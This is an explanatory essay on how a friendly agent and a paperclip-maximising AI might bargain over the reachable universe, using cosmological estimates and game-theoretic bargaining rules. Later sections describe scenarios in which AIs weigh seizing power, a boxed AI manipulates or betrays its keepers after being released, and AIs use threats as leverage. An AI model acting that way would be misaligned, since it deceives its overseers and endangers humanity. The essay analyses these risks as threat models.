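# Dividing the universe between a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser

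## The two agents and the universe they would divide

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent, usually an artificial intelligence (AI), whose only goal is to create as many paperclips as it can. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a stand-in for any powerful agent that is indifferent to human aims. The example uses paperclips because hardly anyone would think a universe full of them was a good outcome. The friendly agent is either an AI that acts for human values or humanity itself with the help of such an AI. If both agents exist and can send machines into space, they have to divide the stars, whether by agreement, by war, or because one of them never reaches space.

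People have argued over the terms of that division for nearly two decades. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces one proposal for making such an AI spare humanity to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early discussion list. The sizes involved make the argument hard to follow. A galaxy would be an enormous amount for humanity but is almost nothing as a fraction of the universe.

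### Why indifference is enough for a conflict

A utility function is a rule that scores every possible future, and an agent prefers futures with higher scores. *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the maximiser by a simple utility function, in which the score is proportional to the number of paperclips and to the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand clips that last a year score the same as one clip that lasts a thousand years. The agent need not be all-knowing. The definition requires only that it choose, between any two actions, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

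That rule does not refer to people at all. The danger to them comes from the resources the maximiser needs. Paperclips take matter, and making and preserving them takes energy, so the maximiser has a reason to acquire both, along with the technology to reach other galaxies and turn them into paperclips too. It never has enough. Human beings live on a planet that weighs about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, which would make 6 × 10^27 one-gram paperclips if the maximiser can use all of the material. The bodies of eight billion people would add roughly 5 × 10^14 more. The maximiser would count leaving any of this alone as a loss, which is the point of the wiki entry's best-known line, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

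The loss can be very small. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap so that Earth still gets daylight. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. But the small size of a loss is not in itself a reason to accept it, and people's survival adds nothing to the maximiser's score.

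Nobody can persuade the maximiser to adopt a kinder goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome by its present goal. The friendly side can only hope to change how many paperclips result from treating humanity well.

### Linear, satiable, selfish and cooperative

The room for a bargain depends on the form of each agent's preferences. People tend to confuse how fast extra resources lose their value to an agent with whose fortunes the agent counts.

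An agent has linear utility if twice the resources are always twice as good for it. The paperclip maximiser is the standard example. It would choose a 51% chance of getting the whole universe, and otherwise nothing, over a guaranteed half.

An agent has satiable utility if extra resources soon add little or nothing to its utility. Someone who mainly wants a long and happy life for the people now on Earth could be like this. For example, an agent's utility might be *s*/(*s* + *g*), where *s* is its share of the universe and *g* is one galaxy's share. One galaxy then has a utility of 0.5, twenty galaxies have 0.952, and the entire universe has just under 1. This agent would prefer twenty galaxies for certain to a 95% chance of everything. If the universe holds 20 billion galaxies, an agent with linear utility would value the gamble 950 million times as much as the twenty galaxies.

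A selfish utility function counts only what happens to the agent itself or to its own group. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how such preferences could arise. The discussion beneath the essay offers a test, which is that a purely selfish agent's expected utility does not change when other people fare better or worse but everyone's actions stay the same. It also gives an example in which you are about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for its twin. A selfish copy takes the one unit, even though you would have wanted it to choose the two before you were copied.

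The maximiser is not selfish. It would melt itself down as the last step of the project if that yielded one more paperclip. It also values paperclips that someone else makes in a galaxy it will never visit as much as those it makes itself, so others can bargain with it by offering to make paperclips.

A cooperative utility function gives some weight to what other agents want. Suppose an agent that values paperclips adds to its own score one thousandth of everybody else's. It will give up a paperclip whenever doing so gives the others more than a thousand units of whatever they care about, and it asks for nothing back. An agent can be willing to trade without caring about others in this way. A maximiser with no concern for humans would still hand over a galaxy if it got more than a galaxy's worth of paperclips in return. It would keep the galaxy if the other side stopped offering those paperclips,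 or if it could take them without giving up the galaxy.

Any combination of these is possible. A dictator who wants only one palace is selfish and satiable, while a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible is linear but not selfish. Human values are harder to classify because people disagree about which description fits them, and some people seem to fit several.

### Three questions that people run together

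Most disputes about the maximiser and humanity concern one of the following:

- Can the friendly side get a large share of the universe, such as a half or a tenth?
- Can it get any share at all?
- Would a small share be enough?

Whether humanity can get a large share depends on how much the friendly agent controls, what each side would lose in a fight, and whether the two sides could trust a treaty. Humanity might get a small share even if it had no power, provided that the maximiser had some slight motive to be generous or somebody else gave it something in return. Whether a small share is enough depends on human values rather than on the maximiser, and Carl Shulman's comparison of 1% of the universe with 100% bears on that question.

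Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, starts from a tweet in which Will Eden suggested that a maximiser might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds. Soares thinks this is wrong. They disagree about whether humanity would get anything, though both could agree that it would not get half the universe. Settling that disagreement would not settle whether a few galaxies would be a good outcome or a terrible one. If humanity ended up with exactly one galaxy, someone with satiable values might feel that things went well, while someone with linear values would mourn the loss of 99.999999995% of everything that mattered.

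### The size of the reachable universe

The two agents would divide the reachable universe, meaning the matter and energy that probes leaving Earth could ever reach. Soares calls it the "universe-shard". It is far smaller than the universe we can see with telescopes, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will pass galaxies at an ever slower rate and will never reach those now beyond a certain distance.

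Ord (2021) calculates that distance in *The Edges of Our Universe*. He measures distances at today's scale, which removes the effect of the expansion of space. Light that set out at the Big Bang and travelled forever would cover 62.9 billion light years. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, and the remaining 16.5 billion is the radius of the region that anyone starting from here could still affect. Based on a recent survey estimate of galaxy density, this region contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which Ord rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. That is less than 5% of the galaxies now in view. He estimates that the region contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

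An older calculation, in *A Map of the Universe* by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, helps narrow this down. It puts the limit slightly lower, at about 15.5 billion light years, and estimates that radio signals sent from Earth would eventually pass some 2 × 10^21 stars. Spread over Ord's 20 billion galaxies, that is an average of 100 billion stars per galaxy. The Milky Way is larger than average, with about 250 billion stars by the count used in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013).

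The table below converts a party's share into stars, using the round figures of 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. A share is the fraction of the reachable universe's resources that goes to that party's aims. The last column divides the stars among eight billion people.

| Share of the reachable universe | Galaxies | Stars | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 billion | 2 × 10^21 | 250 billion |
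| One half | 10 billion | 10^21 | 125 billion |
| 1% | 200 million | 2 × 10^19 | 2.5 billion |
| One millionth | 20,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 250,000 |
| One billionth | 20 | 2 × 10^12 | 250 |
| 5 in 100 billion (5 × 10^-11) | 1 | 100 billion | 12.5 |
| One trillionth (10^-12) | one fiftieth of a galaxy | 2 billion | one star for every four people |
| 5 × 10^-22 | one hundred-billionth of a galaxy | 1 | one star for everybody |

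Even a trillionth of the accessible universe contains two billion suns. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10^85 computing operations, enough to simulate 10^58 human lives. A trillionth of that computing would be enough to simulate 10^46 lives.

Ord calculates that about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the whole, slip out of reach for every year that a civilisation delays its departure. By giving humanity one galaxy, a maximiser would therefore lose about as much as it would by setting off three or four months late. This is a small loss, but an agent with linear utility counts it in full.

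### How far to trust the numbers

The star counts could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true total were at the top of Ord's range, 10^23, a trillionth would be 100 billion stars rather than two billion. One galaxy's share is more certain, because it depends only on the number of galaxies.

That number depends on how fast probes can travel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 4.13 billion galaxies are within range of probes launched at 99% of the speed of light, and 116 million are within range at 50%. They count only bright galaxies, which explains much of the gap between their higher figure and Ord's. On their lower figure, one galaxy would be about 9 parts in a billion, which is more than a hundred times the share in the table but still very small.

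Some writers use other totals. Soares puts a single star system at 10^-24 of the whole, which would require 10^24 stars. That is five hundred times as many as in the table, ten times the top of Ord's range, and more than the 6 × 10^22 that Gott and colleagues estimate for the entire observable universe. Counting mass instead of stars narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Ord puts the total energy of the region at the equivalent of 10^53 kilograms, and an average star weighs about 10^30, so one star would be 10^-23 of the total. The difference matters little if the point is only that one star is a negligible fraction, but it would matter in any calculation that multiplied by that fraction.

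Stars are also a crude measure of resources. They hold a small part of the matter in the universe, and less than 0.1% of their mass will ever be released as starlight. Ord mentions that dropping matter into black holes would release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation with that technology might care more about the amount of matter it has than the amount of starlight. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and it is unclear whether anyone could ever use either. The fractions in the table still hold as long as both parties can use the same things and matter is spread fairly evenly on the largest scales, but they would change if only one party could use the gas.

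All the totals assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Current measurements favour that model but do not rule out others. In some of these, a civilisation could reach an unlimited number of galaxies given enough time, so a share would no longer correspond to a fixed number of stars. In others, the expansion eventually tears galaxies apart, so both agents would need to act quickly.

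### Four views of the division

Writers on the subject have reached four main positions.

- A friendly agent that holds real power of its own can bargain for a large share, because both it and the maximiser would rather divide the universe than fight over it.
- Soares and Yudkowsky hold that a maximiser which had gained control would leave humanity nothing at all.
- Others expect that a powerful AI would probably have some slight concern for humans mixed in with its other goals, and that this would be enough to secure humanity a small share.
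- A further group looks to civilisations elsewhere, which might pay for humanity's share through acausal trade, an exchange between agents that cannot communicate and that each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

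## The view that a friendly agent with real power can bargain for a large share

In a LessWrong discussion in 2010, Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the long-run effects of AI, gave the example of an AI that expects to defeat humanity nine times out of ten if they fight. The two sides can also work together to build new agents that would enforce an agreement between them, and can do so quickly enough to matter. The AI therefore makes a deal that divides the reachable universe 9:1 in its favor. If it contains 20 billion galaxies, humanity would receive two billion, despite being very likely to lose a war.

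The AI could agree to this out of self-interest alone. A paperclip maximiser with a 90% chance of winning a war can expect at most 90% of the possible paperclips by fighting, so a treaty that guarantees it 90% leaves it no worse off. If the war would also damage things it could have used, the treaty is better than fighting. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) applies this reasoning to factions that compete to control the future, and Tomasik credits the political scientist James Fearon with the same observation about states. Two sides that know each other's strength should prefer a negotiated split to a fight, with each side's share close to its chance of victory. This reasoning assumes that the treaty would hold, which a later section examines.

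### What a war would be worth to each side

Suppose that the friendly side would win a war with probability 0.1, that the maximiser would win otherwise, and that the war would destroy 20% of the resources whoever won. Both sides have linear utility, on a scale where the whole universe is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. The winner takes the remaining 80%, so a war is worth:

- 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the friendly side
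- 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the maximiser

These two numbers are the disagreement point, or what each party expects to get if they don't reach a bargain. They add up to 0.80, and war would waste the other 0.20. The friendly agent would refuse any share below 8%, and the maximiser would refuse any share below 72%. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the friendly agent between 8% and 28% to war.

A deal can still be possible when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the maximiser puts its own chances at 90% and the friendly side optimistically puts its own at 30%, they will demand at least 72% and 24% of the universe, which leaves 4% to share out. If the friendly side instead believes its chances are above 35%, the demands add up to more than the whole universe and no treaty can satisfy both. Tomasik suggests that such overconfidence is one reason animals and interest groups fight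 when they could divide the prize.

Self-interest alone does not determine which share between 8% and 28% the friendly side gets. If the maximiser insists on 90%, the friendly side does better by accepting 10% than by fighting for an expected 8%. If the friendly side insists on 25%, the maximiser likewise does better by accepting 75% than by fighting. Predicting or recommending a single share requires a further rule.

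### Two standard rules for dividing the gain

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining rule in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Nash derived the rule from four conditions: the agreement must waste nothing, treat identical parties identically, not depend on the units used to measure utility, and stay the same if options that nobody chose become unavailable.

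If *x* is the friendly side's share, its gain is *x* − 0.08 and the maximiser's gain is (1 − *x*) − 0.72, or 0.28 − *x*. The product of the two gains is 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036 at a share of 10% and 0.17 × 0.03 = 0.0051 at 25%. It peaks at 18%, halfway between the limits of 8% and 28%, where both gains are 0.10 and the product is 0.01. The friendly side therefore gets 18% of the universe and the maximiser gets 82%.

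Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last condition in 1975. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point. Here either side could gain at most 0.20, and each gets half of that, so the answer is again 18%.

The friendly side gets more than Shulman's 10% because war wastes resources. If a war would destroy a fraction *c* of them, its Nash share is 0.1 × (1 − *c*) + *c*/2. This gives 10% when war destroys nothing, 18% when it destroys a fifth, and 30% when it destroys half. If war destroys nothing, the maximiser gains nothing by agreeing and might as well fight. Tomasik notes in a footnote that paperclip and staple maximisers are indifferent between a guaranteed split in proportion to their power and a gamble for everything at the same odds.

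Under the formula, a party can also gain a larger share by being able to do damage, even if it cannot win. If a friendly side has no chance of victory, but a war would still destroy 20% of the universe, its Nash share is 10%. Either side therefore has a reason to acquire weapons, even if it hopes never to use them. A maximiser can also threaten to make things that humans find terrible. *Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats such threats as a serious danger in any bargain between parties with different values. Suppose the friendly side has a 10% chance of winning the same war, and losing would be a tenth as bad for it as winning the whole universe would be good. The threat would then lower its disagreement value from 0.08 to 0.08 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01, and its Nash share from 18% to 13.5%.

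### How the friendly side's preferences change its share

Suppose now that the friendly side's utility is the square root of its share, so a quarter of the universe is half as good as all of it. A war is then worth 0.1 × √0.8 = 0.0894, the same as a guaranteed 0.8%, since √0.008 = 0.0894. This friendly side would accept as little as 0.8% to avoid a war, while the linear one required at least 8%.

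With *s* = √*x*, the Nash split maximises the product of the gains, (*s* − 0.0894) × (0.28 − *s*²). The maximum is where 3*s*² − 0.179*s* − 0.28 = 0, which gives *s* = 0.337 and a share of 11.3%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 12.1%. Under either rule the friendly agent receives a smaller share than the linear agent did but gains more by its own standards, because 11.3% is worth almost four times as much to it as war, while the linear agent's 18% was worth only 2.25 times as much. The friendly agent would also benefit from hiding its preferences, since it could get 18% if the maximiser took it for a linear agent.

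If both sides are averse to risk, the range of splits they would accept is even wider. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* imagines a risk-averse United States and China that each believe they have a 50% chance of decisive advantage. If both had square-root utility and fighting destroyed nothing, each would value a guaranteed quarter as much as a 50% chance of everything. Both would therefore prefer any split between 25:75 and 75:25 to fighting.

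A friendly side with satiable utility gets much less. Its utility might, for example, rise in proportion to its share until it has one millionth of the universe, which is 20,000 galaxies, and then stay at 1. Winning a war would satisfy it completely, even with a fifth of everything destroyed, so war is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to it. At a share of exactly one millionth, the product of gains is 0.9 × 0.279999, or about 0.252. A larger share would reduce the second factor without raising the first, and a smaller share would reduce the first much faster than it raised the second. The Nash rule therefore gives this friendly side one millionth of the universe, which satisfies it completely, and leaves the maximiser with 99.9999%.

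Forethought gives a similar example that involves only humans. One group wants a pleasant civilisation by ordinary standards and takes the Milky Way, while a group of utilitarians takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. But the same people can have different preferences at different levels of wealth. Someone may be easy to satisfy at first but also have a wish that can never be fully satisfied. Once their first needs are met, any further bargain will look to them like one between linear agents.

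Agents can also have increasing returns. Tomasik considers one that values a happy brain at the square of its size, and so would prefer a 50% chance of all matter to a guaranteed half. In the running example, a friendly side with the utility *x*² would value war at 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, the same as a guaranteed 25.3% of the universe. The maximiser will concede up to 28%, so a treaty is still possible, and the Nash rule would give the friendly side 26.7%. But both sides would do better than under a treaty or a war if they drew lots for the whole universe. If the friendly side had a 17.2% chance of winning, its expected utility would be 0.172, compared with 0.071 under the treaty, and the maximiser would expect 82.8% of the paperclips rather than 73.3%.

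### Selfish and cooperative agents

None of these calculations depended on who benefits from the resources. A selfish ruler who wanted as many copies of himself as possible would have linear utility and would bargain for 18%, just as a utilitarian would, while one who wanted only a palace would settle for that. In practice, selfish aims are often limited in this second way. Tomasik expects that many egoists would be happy with a single immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten for backup. Such people would care almost entirely about whether a compromise happens at all. He suggests that egoists could negotiate as a group, as in a group insurance plan, so that no one has to make a deal with each of them separately.

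A cooperative utility function changes the result in a less obvious way. Suppose the friendly side has linear utility but gives paperclips one tenth of the weight of its own aims. Its utility from a share *x* is *x* + 0.1 × (1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.9*x*. War is now worth more to it, because the maximiser would probably win and make paperclips:

- its own aims, if it wins: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- paperclips at one tenth of their number, if it loses: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072
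- total: 0.152

The friendly agent will accept any share *x* above 5.8%, because 0.1 + 0.9*x* is then greater than 0.152. At 5.8%, it gives up 2.2% of the universe compared with what it expected from war, but the maximiser gains 22.2%. The friendly agent values that gain at a tenth as much as its own share, which makes up for the loss. The Nash share is the midpoint between 5.8% and 28%, or 16.9%.

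Caring about paperclips therefore reduces the friendly side's share of the universe from 18% to 16.9%, because the maximiser can bargain harder against an opponent that doesn't want paperclips destroyed. Even counting the value it places on paperclips, the friendly side is slightly worse off, since it values the 16.9% settlement at 0.252 and would have valued the 18% settlement at 0.262. If instead the maximiser gave human aims a tenth of the weight of paperclips, and the friendly side cared nothing for paperclips, the friendly share would be 19.1%. If each side gave the other's aims a tenth of the weight of its own, the share would be 18% again.

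These effects are small compared with those of satiable utility. A friendly side that wants only a millionth of the universe gives up nearly all of its 18% share, while a mildly cooperative one gives up about a sixteenth of that share.

### Trading one kind of resource for another

Tomasik points out that the two sides may want different resources, not the same uniform stuff assumed so far. In his example, the maximiser competes with agents that want to run simulations of happy lives. The maximiser needs planets with iron and carbon to make steel, and the other agents need stars for energy, so the two sides can trade planets for stars.

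This could help a weak party a great deal. Suppose the friendly side values all the stars at 0.6 and all the planets at 0.4, while the maximiser values them the other way round. Each side's chances in war stay the same. The Nash rule now gives the friendly side about 42% of the stars and none of the planets. It values this share at 0.25, compared with 0.18 when resources were uniform, and the maximiser also gains slightly, from 0.82 to 0.833. If the values were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the friendly side would get all the stars and the maximiser all the planets, and each would have 90% of the value it places on everything.

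A real maximiser probably would not have such convenient preferences. Making paperclips takes energy as well as matter, and stars contain far more matter than planets do. Forethought expects little gain from trade between two views that are both linear in resources, because the most efficient use of resources is likely to be very specific and different under each view. The exception is a product that serves both sides. Tomasik imagines staples designed so that paperclips fit inside them. Staple makers could offer to include the paperclips in return for a larger share than their power alone would get them.

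### Armstrong's galaxy and slug

Stuart Armstrong wanted a rule that took better account of differences in power. His *Gains from trade*, subtitled "Slug versus Galaxy", describes a meeting between a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that possibly owns one leaf. A rule that scaled both parties' utilities from 0 to 1 and added them would devote a sizeable part of the galaxy's production to the slug.

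Armstrong proposes scaling each party's utility so that 0 is what it gets by default, without a deal, and 1 is what it would get if it controlled all the other's decisions. Both parties then act to maximise the sum of their scaled utilities. The republic could gain at most one leaf from controlling the slug, so that leaf counts as a full unit, and the republic's other concerns are scaled up in proportion. The slug could gain a galaxy, so each leaf it wants counts for almost nothing, and the republic's wishes dominate the sum.

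In the running example with linear utilities, this works against the friendly side. Controlling the maximiser would raise the friendly side's utility by 0.92, from 0.08 to 1, while controlling the friendly side would raise the maximiser's by only 0.28, from 0.72 to 1. Each unit of resources therefore adds 1/0.92 = 1.09 to the sum if the friendly side gets it and 1/0.28 = 3.57 if the maximiser does. The sum is largest when the maximiser gets everything, so the friendly side would have done better to fight.

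In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai pointed out two related problems. In his first example, Alice and Bob own one unit of resources each. Alice has linear utility. Bob's utility equals his holdings up to one unit, then grows a ninth as fast until he has 1.9 units, where it stops at 1.1. Bob would gain only 0.1 if he controlled Alice, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten. After scaling, each extra unit between 1 and 1.9 is worth 10/9 to him, compared with 1 to Alice. The rule therefore gives Bob 1.9 of the two units and leaves Alice with 0.1, because it scales up his weak desire for more.

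In Dai's second example, Alice and Carol both have linear utility, but Alice owns slightly more, say 1.01 units to Carol's 0.99. Alice could gain 0.99 by controlling Carol, and Carol could gain 1.01 by controlling Alice, so each unit counts slightly more if it goes to Alice, and she gets all of them. If Carol owned slightly more instead, she would get everything. Another commenter added that Alice would turn down a gift of half a unit if Carol got 0.54 with it, because Carol would then own more than Alice.

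Armstrong agreed that Dai had understood the rule correctly. When utilities are linear, the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, and a rule that maximises a sum nearly always chooses one end. He replied that utility already includes an agent's attitude to risk, so an even chance of either end is no worse than the middle. Parties that do not know whom they will meet should also gain on average, since they would win about as often as they lost and the total would be larger. He conceded that anyone could limit the rule to deals that leave nobody worse off than the default. In the running example, that limit would leave the friendly side its minimum of 8%.

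The argument about averages is weak when the bargain is over the whole universe, because a friendly agent that loses everything to a maximiser will have no later deals in which to recover the loss. The agent also knows beforehand that it is the weaker party.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, proposes a similar rule to Armstrong's with a stronger justification. He also sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best outcome and maximises the sum, but he counts only outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as without a deal. He objects that the Nash rule, like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, can require an arbitrator to strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. For example, if an arbitrator has to give one indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash rule selects a coin toss. Under the standard axioms of rational choice, the value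 of the toss to the arbitrator is the average of the two results, so it cannot be higher than both.

This objection matters more if the two sides merge into a single AI with one set of preferences than if they sign a treaty. Two separate agents have no arbitrator, and each can accept a lottery because it prefers that to war. Peitler's rule also often fails to pick a single split when both sides are linear. In the running example, it treats every split from 8% to 28% as equally good.

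The table gives the friendly side's share under each rule. The maximiser's utility is always linear, and the probabilities and the damage from war are the same throughout.

| Friendly side's utility | Least it would accept | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Peitler | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8% | 18% | 18% | anything from 8% to 28% | nothing |
| Square root | 0.8% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
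| Satiable at one millionth | one ten-millionth | one millionth | almost exactly one millionth | one millionth | one millionth |
| Linear, with a tenth of the weight on paperclips | 5.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% | anything from 5.8% to 28% | nothing |

The choice of bargaining rule matters little to a friendly agent that wants only a millionth of the universe. But one that values resources linearly could get anything from nothing to more than a quarter of the universe, depending on the rule, and there is no agreed way to decide which rule two such agents would choose.

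### Ten AIs that watch each other

The friendly side might also get its power from allies. *Defect or Cooperate*, an essay from a series on designing friendly AI, describes ten AIs loose on the internet, each with a different goal. Clippy, a paperclip maximiser, controls a tenth of the computers they share. It can cooperate until they have all escaped Earth's gravity and can set off in different directions, or it can try to seize everything now.

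Let *F* be the probability that the grab succeeds, and *G* the probability that Clippy ends up with its tenth if it cooperates, which requires that none of the others succeeds in a grab. The essay puts the solar system at about 10^30 paperclip-years, with earlier years counting slightly more. Clippy then expects:

- from cooperation: *G* × 0.1 × 10^30
- from defection: *F* × 10^30

The 10^30 cancels out, so Clippy cooperates if *G* is at least ten times *F*. If the other nine would catch and destroy a defector 99% of the time, *F* is 0.01 and *G* is about 0.99, so cooperation is worth almost ten times as much as defection. If they would succeed 90% of the time, Clippy expects 0.09 of the total from cooperation and 0.10 from defection, so defection might just be worthwhile. If they would succeed only half the time, every AI whose values allowed it would defect at once.

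On these assumptions, the group's break-even success rate is about 91%. This sets *G* equal to the chance that the group defeats a single defector. If Clippy were sure that nobody else would try, *G* would be 1 and the group would need to succeed only 90% of the time. If all nine others tried, each with the same independent chance of success, the group would need to win about 94% of the time. In every case the group has to be very good at defeating defectors, because each AI risks only a tenth to gain the other nine tenths.

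The essay argues that its assumptions are pessimistic, because it assumes no kilogram of matter could ever serve two of the AIs at once. Some of the other AIs might also offer Clippy a different bargain, letting it live and make paperclips if it accepts a change to its values that forbids harming humans. Clippy might agree, depending on its chances in a fight. One reader replied that none of this would help without a clearer idea of how anyone would kill an AI. The objection is fair, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on the group's success rate, and the essay's figures for that rate are only illustrative.

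### Power when the bargain is made

All the large shares in this section come from the friendly side's ability to win, to do damage, or to join others who can. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens as that ability fades. In his model, humans have two kinds of leverage over an AI that does not care about them. The AI may depend on human labour, institutions and infrastructure, and humans may be able to inflict losses on it if bargaining fails. He measures both as fractions of what the AI could produce with all resources at full productivity. Humans can stay as well off as they were before AI only if the two fractions add up to more than the share of resources needed to keep them that well off.

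Mohseni expects both to shrink, because an AI with its own robots and chip factories no longer needs people, and the losses that humans can inflict become a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows. He assumes these trends rather than deriving them, and he tests whether humans do as well as they did before AI, not how many galaxies they get. Under the Nash formula, a friendly side that had no chance of victory but could still destroy one millionth of the universe would receive half a millionth, or 10,000 galaxies.

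That figure assumes the two sides split the gains from peace equally. Mohseni lets the stronger party take more of them because it is more patient, acts faster or can commit more firmly. If the maximiser took nine tenths of the gains in the running example, the friendly share would fall from 18% to 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 10%. If it took all of them, the friendly side would get 8%, the same as it could expect from war.

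Vladimir Nesov, to whom Shulman was replying in 2010, doubted that there would be any bargain because he assumed that the winner would take full control. An agent can trade only what it controls, so game theory cannot help people once the AI is using their atoms for something else. After one agent wins, the others' preferences matter only if the winner's preferences give them weight. In the running example, Nesov expects the friendly side to have no chance of victory and no capacity for damage, which would make its Nash share zero.

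Shulman answered that the assumption is false in some plausible circumstances, so it doesn't justify dismissing humanity's prospects as astronomically small. Someone 99% sure that Nesov was right, who thought the running example described the remaining 1%, would expect the friendly side to get 0.18% of the universe on average, or 36 million galaxies. A linear agent would value that prospect as much as getting 36 million galaxies for certain, while an agent that wanted only a millionth of the universe would see a 99% chance of getting nothing.

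## The view that a maximiser would leave humanity nothing

Like Nesov, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect the winner to take everything. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how very capable AI could go wrong. They argue that neither trade nor decision theory would give a maximiser that had gained control any reason to spare humanity.

People looking for a reason the maximiser would spare humans usually think of some service humans could perform. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, accepts that keeping humans for this purpose would yield some paperclips, but argues that the maximiser would look for a plan that yielded more and generally find one. Instead of employing humans, it could take them apart and build machines designed for the work. If it valued what they had learned from life,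 it could record every brain, then simulate many more kinds of mind in many more situations. The entry recommends estimating how many paperclips the maximiser could make by converting every galaxy within reach, then asking how sparing humans could raise that number.

Sparing humans could increase the number of paperclips only if somebody gave the maximiser something in return that it could not take for itself. Humans may have something like that to offer while they still control whether the maximiser can act at all. Soares's 2022 essay is mostly about whether humans could make such a trade by offering a maximiser its freedom.

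### When a logical agent cooperates

A maximiser that made a deal for its freedom would have to keep its side after it was already free. An agent that considered only the future effects of its choice would break the deal, because doing so could not cause it to be confined again. Under logical decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. Keeping the deal might then be worthwhile, because the humans' decision to free the maximiser could have depended on whether it would do so.

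The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in box A if it expects an agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take box B as well. Box B always contains $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the two choices are worth on average:

- box A alone: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The first is larger whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so an agent using logical decision theory takes one box even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip.

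Soares wrote his essay to correct people who conclude that such agents are cooperative by nature. In his parable, a being called Omicron fills both boxes and invites the agent to take either or both. The agent takes both. It took one box in Newcomb's problem because that made it richer, but here taking just one would leave it $1,000 poorer.

The same goes for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A maximiser cooperates with another agent whose choice depends on the maximiser's, because it gets more paperclips that way. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock will cooperate regardless.

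There is one technical exception, in which the maximiser should cooperate even with rocks. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 paperclips, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A tenth of the maximiser's opponents are rocks, which always cooperate. The others cooperate only with agents that would also cooperate with a rock. If the maximiser cooperates with everyone, it gets 3 paperclips per game. If it defects against the rocks, it gets 5 from a tenth of its games and 1 from the rest, where both players defect, for an average of 1.4.

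Soares accepts this but doubts that the universe is like that. The maximiser's choice depends on how many paperclips each opponent can offer, and humans who could hand over half the reachable universe would offer a great many. To deter the maximiser from exploiting humans, aliens would need to offer trade worth more than that half. Soares doubts that all the aliens put together would offer so much, or that many of them would object to the exploitation.

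### The maximiser in the box

Humans are a cooperate-rock if they will release the maximiser whatever it does afterwards. Soares imagines people who have locked a maximiser in a computer and want half the universe in return for letting it out. He doesn't expect such a negotiation to happen, because a superintelligence would hack or manipulate its keepers, and the decision would probably belong to a bureaucracy that feared that a competitor was close behind. He sets both problems aside to see whether the deal would work without them.

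The keepers inspect the AI's code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise to give humanity half the universe. That would give humanity a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for the next AI, so they release it. Once the maximiser has finished gathering resources, it considers whether they would have kept it locked up if it had been going to betray them. They would have released it anyway, because a traitor's code would have looked the same to them. Betrayal therefore doubles its paperclips and leaves its chance of release unchanged.

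Let *p* be the probability that the keepers release this particular AI if it is going to pay, and *q* the probability that they release it if it is going to betray them. If it gets nothing while it is locked up, and the price of freedom is a share *s* of the universe, it expects:

- from paying: *p* × (1 − *s*)
- from betrayal: *q*

The maximiser gives up a share *s* of the universe only if *q* is below *p* × (1 − *s*). If the share is half, being willing to give it up must more than double the chance that the keepers release the AI. If *p* is 0.9, for example, *q* has to be below 0.45. In Soares's story *p* and *q* are equal, so the maximiser would give up nothing.

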